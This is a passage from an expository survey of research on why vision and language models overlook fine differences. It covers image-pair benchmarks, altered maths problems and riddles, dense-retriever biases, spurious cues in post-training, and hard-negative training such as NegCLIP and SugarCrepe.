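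A network can also miss a difference because the detail never reached it. Suppose a system shrinks each image to a quarter of its width and height by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. If two pictures differ only in the position of a thin line within one column of blocks, the shrunken versions are identical. The network then misses the difference without relying on an easier cue, and changing its training could not recover the line's original position.

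Detail can also disappear inside the encoder. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), researchers tried to rebuild drone photographs of power lines from visual tokens, the lists of numbers through which a vision-language model represents an image. As a control, they repeated the attempt with shuffled tokens. They scored how much of the scene's structure they had recovered:

| Model | Separate image encoder? | Structure recovered |
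|---|---|---|
| Fuyu | No | 0.65 |
| Gemma4 | No | 0.31 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0.02 |

The scores with shuffled tokens were near zero for the two models without encoders. InternVL used at least as many numbers per image as those models, so the size of the representation doesn't explain the gap. The result suggests that image encoders discard much of the spatial detail, but the detail may survive in a form that this reconstruction method could not recover.

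Even when a representation retains the detail, a rule that uses only overall similarity will miss it. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested this with 1,000 questions, each showing four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others. The rule was to pick the view whose representation was least similar to the other three. With CLIP encoders, this was right 19 to 22 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When two things had swapped places, it was right at most 9.9 percent of the time.

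The researchers imposed this rule of matching purely by resemblance, and the encoders did not learn it as a shortcut for the task. The low scores therefore show that overall similarity is a poor guide to such contradictions, but they don't show whether the encoders had lost the information needed to detect them.

### Three causes and how to test for them

A missed difference can have at least three causes, which call for different tests.

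| Cause | What happened to the detail | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never captured | Low resolution or the encoder's design removed it | Enlarge the relevant part of the image, and try to decode the detail from the earliest layers | The model succeeds with the enlarged image, and decoding fails with the original |
| Suppressed in training | The network could have kept it, but another cue already did the work (feature suppression) | Retrain the same network with the other cue removed or randomised | A probe can now read the detail |
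| Encoded but unused | The representation contains it, but the answer does not depend on it | Probe the representation, then refit the readout | The probe succeeds, and refitting corrects the answer |

Suppression fits the argument that the two faults are the same, because an easier cue prevented the network from keeping the detail. Loss through low resolution doesn't fit it at all. Details that a model encodes but doesn't use fit it only in some cases. When a vision-language model counts four legs on a five-legged dog, the learned association between dogs and four legs is acting as a shortcut. But a model may also encode the difference between two surfaces but fail to describe it because it has had too little training in describing such differences.

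A probe on the final layer can't show whether the network discarded a missing detail or never captured it, but probes on several layers can help. Stojnić and colleagues tested an image network with five blocks and found that probes could predict the compression setting well after only two. In the deeper blocks, the probes became less accurate when the network was trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept improving when compression strongly predicted the category. Whether the detail survived depended on how useful it was in training. Discarding it was desirable here, but the same process could remove a detail that a later task requires.

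A model can also take shortcuts on tests of what it sees. *Learning to Look* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could locate the visible part of an image. The rest was hidden by painting it black or grey, by blanking its internal representation, or by giving the encoder only the visible part. The model scored better with painting and blanking, but the paper attributes most of this performance to semantic shortcuts. For example, a model that recognises half a dog could guess which side of the picture is missing.

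### VDiff-Bench and the missing identical pairs

Benchmarks built from image pairs measure how often models miss differences, and some of their results also contain hints about the cause. *VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 questions about 1,543 pairs. Each question offered four statements: the real difference, two plausible but false differences, and a claim that the images were the same.

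The benchmark has ten categories of change. Wan and colleagues group five as semantic changes, such as an object that moves, disappears or changes colour. Four are low-level changes, which affect noise, texture, illumination or the colour of the whole image. The tenth category, changes to written text, is separate. The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the models, and how often each wrongly chose "no difference" across all questions.

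| Model | Semantic changes | Low-level changes | Chose "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 90.0 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.0 | 40.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 70.6 | 33.3 | 24.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.7 | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.5 | 8.7 | 43.1 |

The three lowest-scoring models, which are small at 7 to 8 billion parameters, chose "no difference" on 51.3 to 80.9 percent of the low-level questions. That answer is always wrong because every pair of images contains a change. A model that can't detect any change would score zero if it always chose "no difference", but 33.3 percent if it picked at random among the other three statements. The lowest scores therefore reflect how readily a model reports a change as well as how well it detects one. Because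 the test has no identical pairs, it doesn't measure how often a model reports a change that isn't there.

Grok 4.3 scored 5.3 percent on noise and 15.3 percent on texture, but 87.1 percent on the colour of the whole image. Low resolution could produce this pattern. Wan and colleagues made the noisy images by adding independent random noise to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would reduce the standard deviation to 15/4, or about 3.8, but would leave a uniform colour shift of 12, the largest they used, unchanged. Grok's score of 55.9 percent on illumination fits this explanation less well, since averaging also preserves overall brightness.

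The small models' failures need another explanation, because these models also missed most of the colour shifts. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 21.8 percent on them, InternVL3.5-8B 6.1 percent and LLaVA-OneVision 1.4 percent. The models may have learned to ignore overall colour, or may have detected the change but not counted it as a difference.

Wan and colleagues conclude that size helps but isn't enough, since Grok did much worse than the Kimi models. They suggest that training data, training objectives and visual encoding may determine whether a large model makes precise comparisons. Their experiment can't show which of these matters, because the models differ in all of them.

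The questions also contain a surface cue. A baseline that used only the capitalisation and punctuation of the statements scored 57.6 percent on changes of position and 61.2 percent on objects that appeared or disappeared, beating Gemini 2.5 Flash in both categories. A model could therefore use this shortcut to answer many of these questions correctly without noticing the difference between the images. In most other categories the baseline scored close to 33.3 percent, so this objection applies less to the low-level results.

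### DiffSpot and false alarms

For *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took web pages and changed one visual property of one element in the code, such as font weight or corner roundness. They kept a pair of screenshots only if the pixels changed inside that element and nowhere else. This gave 3,900 changed pairs, spread equally over 13 properties and three levels of difficulty. They also included 500 pairs of identical screenshots.

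The 13 models had to list the differences in their own words, and a language model judged whether each list included the real change. Human reviewers checked 477 of its verdicts, and a majority of the reviewers agreed with 97.1 percent of them. The table shows results for seven of the models, in percent.

| Model | Real changes identified | False reports on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7 | 1.6 |
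| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on VDiff-Bench, but Kimi was eight times as likely to report a change between identical screenshots. GLM-4.6V-Flash reported changes between identical screenshots more often than it identified real ones. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-235B never raised a false alarm, mainly because it reported almost no changes.

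The scores are far below those on VDiff-Bench. The images and changes differ, and so does the task. A model that has to produce its own list must find the change, select it as worth mentioning and describe it correctly, while a model given four statements can check the images for what they describe.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models miss changes because the changes are small. Across the 13 properties, how often models identified a change had almost no correlation with the average number of changed pixels (−0.08) or with the distance between CLIP's representations of the two screenshots (0.06). No model identified more than 26.7 percent of the changes to colour gradients, even though these altered many pixels. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 87 percent of the changes that moved whole rows of text.

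This counts against size as the main reason some properties are harder than others, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant. When Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the change within each property, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 60.5 percent of the largest changes and 22.7 percent of the smallest. With only 13 properties, a moderate correlation between size and difficulty could also have gone undetected.

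### VLM-SubtleBench and a human comparison

Kim, Lee and Park (2026) compared models with people in *VLM-SubtleBench*, a benchmark of about 13,000 questions on pairs of similar images, including photographs, medical scans, aerial pictures and simple drawn shapes. People answered 95.5 percent of a sample correctly. The best model, GPT-5-thinking, scored 77.8 percent, and guessing would give 43.3 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now.

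The gap between GPT-5-thinking and people depended on the kind of question. Both scored about 93 percent at judging which face showed a stronger emotion. When asked which of two video frames came first, people scored 93 percent and the model scored 60.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Ordering frames requires knowledge of how events unfold as well as good perception, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed a visual difference.

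The drawn shapes allowed a more controlled test, because Kim and colleagues could vary one or two features at a time. They tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. When one shape changed in brightness by 5 percent, the model did little better than guessing, and it needed a change of roughly 25 percent to score above 70. When a shape disappeared, the model was almost always right if the picture held four or fewer shapes, but its accuracy fell below 60 percent with more than 32. Larger shapes were easier to track. Resolution alone does not easily explain the effect of crowding, because the missing shape can be just as large in a crowded picture. The model seems to have had trouble keeping track of many objects across two images.

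### What the scores can separate

Testing the same model on altered inputs reveals more about which of the three causes is responsible than a single benchmark score does. When Kim and colleagues drew boxes around the regions where two images differed most, GPT-5-main's accuracy on missing or added objects rose from 75.4 to 86.5 percent. The boxes added no resolution, so in many of the corrected cases the model had probably captured the object but failed to compare it. The boxes may also have given some answers away by marking the right place. They slightly reduced accuracy on several other kinds of question, where the images differed in many places.

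Additional reasoning can also reveal that a model encoded detail it didn't use, but only if the models being compared encode images in the same way. In DiffSpot, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B identified almost four times as many changes as the Instruct version. The Instruct version might have encoded changes that it didn't report. However, the two versions also differ in training, and the smaller pair of Qwen3-VL models showed almost no gain.

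None of the three benchmarks can identify suppression, because that would require knowing what the same model would have learned without the competing cue. Training the model further comes closer to identifying it. After Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their validation set of about 1,300 questions, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 69.5 percent. A set that small is more likely to have taught the model to use details it already encoded than to encode new ones. The gain was 19 points for the number of objects but only 2.3 for the order of events.

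For a closed model, outsiders can usually change only the input. They could take the pairs that the model gets wrong and show it each pair again, once with a box around the changed region and once with that region enlarged. If the box is enough to correct the answer, the model had probably captured the detail. If only the enlargement helps, resolution was probably the problem. If neither helps, training may have suppressed the detail or the model may be failing to use it, and telling these apart requires access to the model's representations and the means to retrain it.

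## Whether language models still go by resemblance

A language model receives every word of its input, so low resolution can't explain why it overlooks a changed word. Early text experiments used small models trained for a single task, while newer ones use general-purpose models, which may have been trained on the test problems and their answers.

### Word overlap and negation

Much of the early work used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, with datasets such as MultiNLI. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues described "annotation artifacts" in such datasets, patterns left by how people wrote the sentences. Negation words, for example, were a sign of contradiction.

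In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen released HANS, a test of whether one sentence entails another, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will say it does. Half of the items are real entailments, so such a model scores 50 percent.

PAWS, also from 2019, tests whether models can tell if two texts that share almost all their words mean the same thing, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier collections scored below 40 percent. Adding PAWS examples to their training data raised accuracy to 85 percent. This fits the data view, because the models learned to use word order once the training data required it.

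In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two older language encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI and then tested them on HANS. BERT scored roughly 84 percent on ordinary MultiNLI questions but only about 52 percent on HANS. RoBERTa, which has a similar design but learned from much more text, scored 74.5 percent on HANS.

The researchers also tested which surface patterns the models relied on. They used a language model to edit each pattern out of a sentence pair while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its presence multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten in the training data. A model therefore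 doesn't always use a pattern that is strongly correlated with a label in its training data.

RoBERTa's advantage did not extend to every shortcut. On CivilComments, where mentions of particular groups of people correlate with toxicity, its worst-group accuracy was 55.7 percent, compared with 59.0 for BERT.

### Changing a familiar problem

General-purpose models need a different test, in which researchers change a number, a clause or a premise in a well-known problem and check whether the model still gives the old answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) argues that a model that has memorised the answer should keep giving it after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail on a paraphrase that preserves the meaning. A model that works out the answer should change it when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does.

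A wrong answer to an altered problem has several possible explanations. One is memorisation, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines narrowly as near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen. Another is a shortcut rule, where the model applies a method it has learned without checking that it still fits. The new problem may also just be harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that even new numbers change the mathematics. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

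| Explanation | New numbers, same method | New condition, different method | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Fails | Fails | The original answer |
| Shortcut rule | Succeeds | Fails | Whatever the old method gives |
| Difficulty alone | Mostly succeeds | Fails more often | No particular pattern |

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is the best-known early test of this kind. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes it as turning mathematics problems into templates whose numbers and other surface details researchers can change. Such studies showed that models' answers could depend heavily on seemingly superficial details. But they mostly left the method of solution unchanged, so they could not detect when a model applied a method to a problem it didn't fit.

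*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added that comparison. Twelve doctoral students made two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American competition problems. Both versions stayed close to the original wording but had new answers. The original method still solved the simple version, while the hard version needed a different, more difficult method. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 18 models tested.

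| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B shows the clearest signs of memorised answers. On problems from MATH's training set, its accuracy fell from 32.3 percent on the originals to 7.3 percent after simple changes. On problems from the test set, which it was less likely to have seen, its accuracy was 5.2 percent on the originals and 7.8 percent after simple changes. o1-mini's accuracy did not fall after simple changes, so memorised answers can't explain its high score on the originals.

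The fall after hard changes is more ambiguous because those problems are designed to be harder. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second. That happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

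Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 wrong attempts, it correctly inferred that the three must be consecutive but did not account for their order, and arrived at 1/12 again. The steps in those attempts looked like reasoning, but they solved the old problem instead of the new one.

Huang and colleagues estimated how common such errors were by inspecting 20 failures from each of two models on hard versions of problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's failures and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, in which they include methods applied without checking. Every model solved an easier version but failed the hard one on at least 20 percent of all problems, so o1-mini's memorisation errors would amount to about 8 percent of all problems, or half of its 16-point drop. This estimate is rough, since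 8 cases out of 20 are compatible with a true share from about 19 to 64 percent.

### Riddles without the trick

If the altered problem is easier than the original, a model's failure on it can't be blamed on added difficulty. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, ten times each. They also gave six riddles to each of 100 people.

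To check for memorisation, they showed each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and had it continue the text. The last column of the table shows the share of riddles each model completed almost word for word. All figures are percentages.

| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
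| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8 percent of their errors on them involved looking for a trick. Difficulty probably doesn't explain this, since people found the altered riddles much easier than the originals.

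Memory seems to be part of the cause. The better a model could recall a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a 50 percent chance to about 43 percent. This effect is modest, and Qwen3.5-397B failed on half the altered riddles although it could complete only one original almost word for word. Many errors therefore probably came from a general rule that riddles have tricks. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered ones, so a model can remember a riddle without repeating its answer.

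Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is reasonable, since almost every riddle online has one. This could justify a guess when the wording is unclear, but the wording is clear when a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Monday.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants lacked the memories that seem to have misled the models, and people who knew the original might make the same mistake. A few answer keys are also debatable. One original riddle mentions a railroad crossing, then asks whether you can spell "that" without any Rs. The altered version swaps the Rs for Ts, but its supposedly literal answer still depends on the same pun. However, a few such items among 30 pairs could not produce a gap of 34 points.

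The models also had little room to reason, because they answered without extended thinking and the prompt called for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation.

### Telling recall from other habits

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently giving the original puzzle's solution.

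A model that ignores a change to a problem is not always recalling the original. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three leading models on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. When the researchers removed some of the examples, the models gave some answers they could not have derived from those that remained. They may have memorised the published solutions or filled the gaps with patterns from widely spoken languages. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations.

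*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that language models often choose the same solution to a puzzle that has several, with no sign that they are recalling it. The researchers removed clues from published puzzles so that several solutions became valid, including the original. Models that had memorised the original should have favoured it, but three open models gave it about as often as a forecast that assumed no such preference. The differences were at most 0.6 percentage points, with margins of error of roughly 5 to 6. Pairs of models settled on the same default solution in 119 of 144 comparisons. The original accounted for 33 percent of these agreements, less than the 42 percent expected if models chose at random. The paper links the defaults to the order in which models search for solutions, rather than to recall. The researchers don't know whether the models had seen the puzzles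 in training, so this is not evidence that models ignore puzzles they have memorised.

Familiar facts can help or hinder in a similar way. *MemoReason* (2026) compared how well nine models reasoned about real documents and about versions with fictitious names and details. Every model did significantly worse on the fictitious documents when the answers changed with the details, but only three did when the answers stayed the same. So the replaced details alone don't seem to have made the documents much harder to reason about. The models apparently did better when the text agreed with what they already knew.

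### Sentence patterns in place of subject matter

A model can also rely on the form of a question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

To study this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models further on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. In facts about countries, for instance, the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. They then tested the models on the same facts, using both the original pattern and patterns from other types of fact. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and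 the largest, with 13 billion.

| Test wording | 1B: own pattern | 1B: other pattern | 13B: own pattern | 13B: other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

The models could complete a fact in its usual pattern but often failed when the same fact appeared in another subject's pattern. If they had memorised only which names go together, the pattern would have mattered much less. Replacing the words that stated the relation with antonyms hardly affected accuracy, so the models made little use of those words.

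However, accuracy collapsed when random words filled the same grammatical slots. The models must therefore have relied on some familiar wording as well as the pattern of parts of speech, so "sentence pattern" is a fair description of the shortcut only if it includes the wording.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in models they had not trained. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy with synonyms was 69 percent for templates they classed as familiar and 36 percent for the others. They could not see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a template as familiar for a given message if GPT-4o had answered correctly with the template's exact wording. A model that fails with one wording will probably also fail with a near-synonym, whatever the reason, so some of the 33-point gap follows from the definition. The experiments with OLMo-2 are better evidence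 because the researchers chose which sentence patterns to pair with which facts. They also report that patterns from unrelated tasks can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Retrieval by similarity

A dense retriever searches by resemblance. It encodes a question and each passage separately as lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. Many systems pass these passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

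This usually works. On a standard set of questions with about 2.7 million passages, the retriever Dragon+ had a recall of 0.74 for its top ten results. But a passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether retrievers notice the difference. They built pairs of passages for 250 questions per experiment, varying one property at a time. Retrievers gave higher scores to passages that:

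- used exactly the same form of a name as the question, rather than a variant such as "United States" for "US";
- had the relevant sentence at the beginning;
- contained little besides that sentence;
- repeated the name of the person or thing in question.

Most retrievers also preferred a passage with the answer to a similar one without it, but this preference was often weaker than the others. Contriever, which was trained without labelled questions, did not have it. The view about the training objective would predict this, since the other texts in a contrastive batch would seldom include a passage on the same subject but without the answer.

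Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether these preferences would outweigh the presence of the answer. One passage repeated the name from the question and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, but with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four repeated after it. Each of the eight retrievers chose the passage with the answer less than 10 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. The best, ReasonIR-8B, chose it 8.0 percent of the time, and Dragon+ chose it 1.2 percent of the time.

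A simplified calculation shows how the unrelated sentences could have this effect. Suppose a retriever represents a passage by the average of its sentences, the sentence with the answer has a similarity of 0.9 to the question, and the other eight have a similarity of 0. The passage then scores 0.9/9, or 0.1. A short passage with a similarity of 0.5 and no answer easily beats it. (Some of the retrievers do average over a passage, though by word pieces rather than sentences, while others use a single summary representation.)

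Few real documents place an answer among sentences on an unrelated subject, so the failure rate in ordinary searches is probably much lower. But when retrieval does fail, the effect on the final answer can be large. GPT-4o answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly when given the passage with the answer. With the passage that retrievers preferred, its accuracy was slightly lower than with no passage, and adding a false answer to that passage reduced accuracy further.

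Altered problems create a similar risk. Huang and colleagues searched their 279 original mathematics problems using the hard version of each, and the matching original almost always came first. They also found that showing a model the original problem with its solution could make it worse at the hard version. A system that looks up similar solved problems would therefore tend to find an example that could mislead it.

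### Spurious cues in post-training

Post-training, the further training a language model goes through after learning from large text collections, can introduce its own shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also train it to avoid bad ones.

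The researchers planted an irrelevant pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of the training examples. In some tasks, correct answers always contained a particular word, and in others they came from an unnaturally narrow range. The table shows average accuracy in percent, first with the pattern in 10 percent of examples and then in 90.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
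| Mathematics: a particular word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 only | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a passage: a particular word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions about a passage: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Following instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

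DPO and KTO did better than SFT in mathematics, but SFT did better on most questions about passages. A planted word made almost no difference in either task, even when it appeared in 90 percent of the examples. The largest drop in accuracy came from training on "no answer", which teaches a model to withhold answers as well as to follow an irrelevant cue. Larger models were not reliably less affected. The SFT accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2 to 7.0 percent, a larger drop than in the smaller models.

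DPO and KTO may be stable partly because they were trained less aggressively. SFT made three passes through the data, while the other two made one, and SFT's learning rate was four to seven times higher. A method that changes a model less will preserve more of its earlier abilities, along with any earlier faults. A fairer comparison would match how much each method changed the model.

Such patterns also occur in data that nobody has tampered with. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, and found that length and formatting often predicted which answer was preferred. They did not test whether any model had learned to use these cues.

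### What scale and reasoning have changed

Larger models and more training text have weakened some shortcuts much more than others. RoBERTa did far better than BERT on HANS but no better on CivilComments. Among the OLMo-2 models, the largest did best on paraphrases of familiar patterns, but was no better than the smallest when a fact appeared in another subject's pattern. Newer models were not consistently better at the altered riddles either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1.

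Training models to reason at length seems to help more with altered mathematics problems. After hard changes to the problems, o1-mini kept 83 percent of its original accuracy and GPT-4o kept 59 percent, although all the models wrote out their steps. The two Gemini 2.0 Flash models are a fairer comparison because they are closely related. The thinking version kept 85 percent and the ordinary version 76 percent, a smaller difference in the same direction.

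This evidence comes from models that are now old, and several newer studies lack the most important comparison, between the same model's answers with and without extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues turned off extended thinking, *Load-Bearing Context* did not compare reasoning modes, and Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models. Their results show that resemblance still misleads recent models when they answer quickly, but not how often it does so when the same models take time to reason.

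Language models probably still go by resemblance, though less often than they used to. Strong models can solve a familiar problem with new numbers, but may still go wrong when a small change makes the familiar method or answer invalid. Retrievers are a separate case, because a language model's reasoning can't help if the retriever doesn't give it the passage containing the answer.

Average accuracy would hide most of language models' remaining reliance on resemblance. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 35 percent of the altered riddles right. If one question in a hundred were an altered version of a familiar one, a model with that success rate on them would lose only 0.65 percentage points overall.

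## Whether harder comparisons and finer labels teach fine discrimination

If a model overlooks a detail because it seldom needed that detail during training, then training that requires the detail should help. Researchers have added hard negatives, which are non-matching examples that closely resemble the matching one. They have also replaced broad labels with finer ones and trained models on minimal pairs.

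The four views predict somewhat different results. On the data view, a model will learn the detail once enough examples depend on it, but it will also learn any other cue that separates those examples. On the view about learning order, it will learn the easiest of these cues first, so hard negatives that also differ in an easier cue will not teach the detail. If the objective is the problem, harder comparisons should improve the encoder even when the images stay the same, though perhaps it will capture other cues less well, as with colour and shape. If the encoder already captures the detail, a little extra training should be enough, because only the readout has to change.

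### Captions with swapped words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP and similar models are sensitive to how the words of a caption fit together. A "bag of words" is a text treated as an unordered collection of words. One test required a model to match an image to one of two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another test swapped the properties of two objects. A third offered the original caption and four versions with the words reordered.

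CLIP chose the right caption 63 percent of the time for relations and 62 percent for properties, where guessing would give 50. On the word-order test, it scored 46 and 59 percent on two image collections, where guessing would give 20. CLIP did poorly on these tests, but it was still somewhat sensitive to word order.

To find out why, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image collections and measured how well models could still match images with captions. Most models did only slightly worse, and the same was true when the researchers cut the images into pieces and shuffled the pieces. The captions in these collections differ so much that a model can usually match them to images by the things they mention. Contrastive training on similar data therefore does little to teach a model who is eating whom.

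Their remedy, NegCLIP, added two kinds of hard negative to CLIP's training. For each caption, they made a false version by swapping nouns, adjectives or other parts of the sentence. They also added images that closely resembled those in the batch, along with their captions. A model that ignores word order can't distinguish a caption from its swapped version, so its loss stays high until it learns to tell them apart.

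After this training, accuracy rose from 63 to 81 percent on relations and from 62 to 71 percent on properties. The word-order scores rose to 86 and 91 percent. NegCLIP did about as well as CLIP on ordinary recognition and retrieval.

Brief additional training was enough to produce these gains, as the readout view predicts. CLIP has no separate readout for this task; it measures the similarity between an image's representation and a caption's. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to this comparison, not to either representation by itself. NegCLIP's results cannot confirm that, because the extra training could also have changed the encoders.

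### Choosing the caption without the image

The gains also had a simpler explanation. Grass does not eat horses, so a model can reject that caption without looking at the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from existing tests to two models that never saw the images. One rated how plausible a sentence was and the other checked its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, one of these text-only models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

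Hsieh and colleagues then built a test without these giveaways. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible false captions, and people removed any that happened to be true of the image. They also measured how much more plausible and grammatical each true caption was than its false partner, and kept a set of pairs in which the true and false captions had the advantage equally often. On these 7,512 pairs, the two text-only models scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

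The table compares this test with an older kind of test that the researchers rebuilt from the same image collection. "Replaced" means the false caption contains a new word or phrase, and "swapped" means two parts of the caption have changed places. All figures are percentages.

| | Older test: replaced | Older test: swapped | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.7 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 63.3 |
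| Further training, no hard negatives | 77.1 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Further training with replaced words | 94.5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| Further training with swapped words | 82.9 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| People | 95.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.5 |

Training on swapped captions raised accuracy on swaps by 25.7 points more than further training alone in the older test, but by only 5.4 points more in SugarCrepe. Most of the gain in the older test therefore seems to have come from learning to recognise odd sentences. The 5.4 points may reflect real learning, but CLIP gained more, 7.6 points, from further training without hard negatives.

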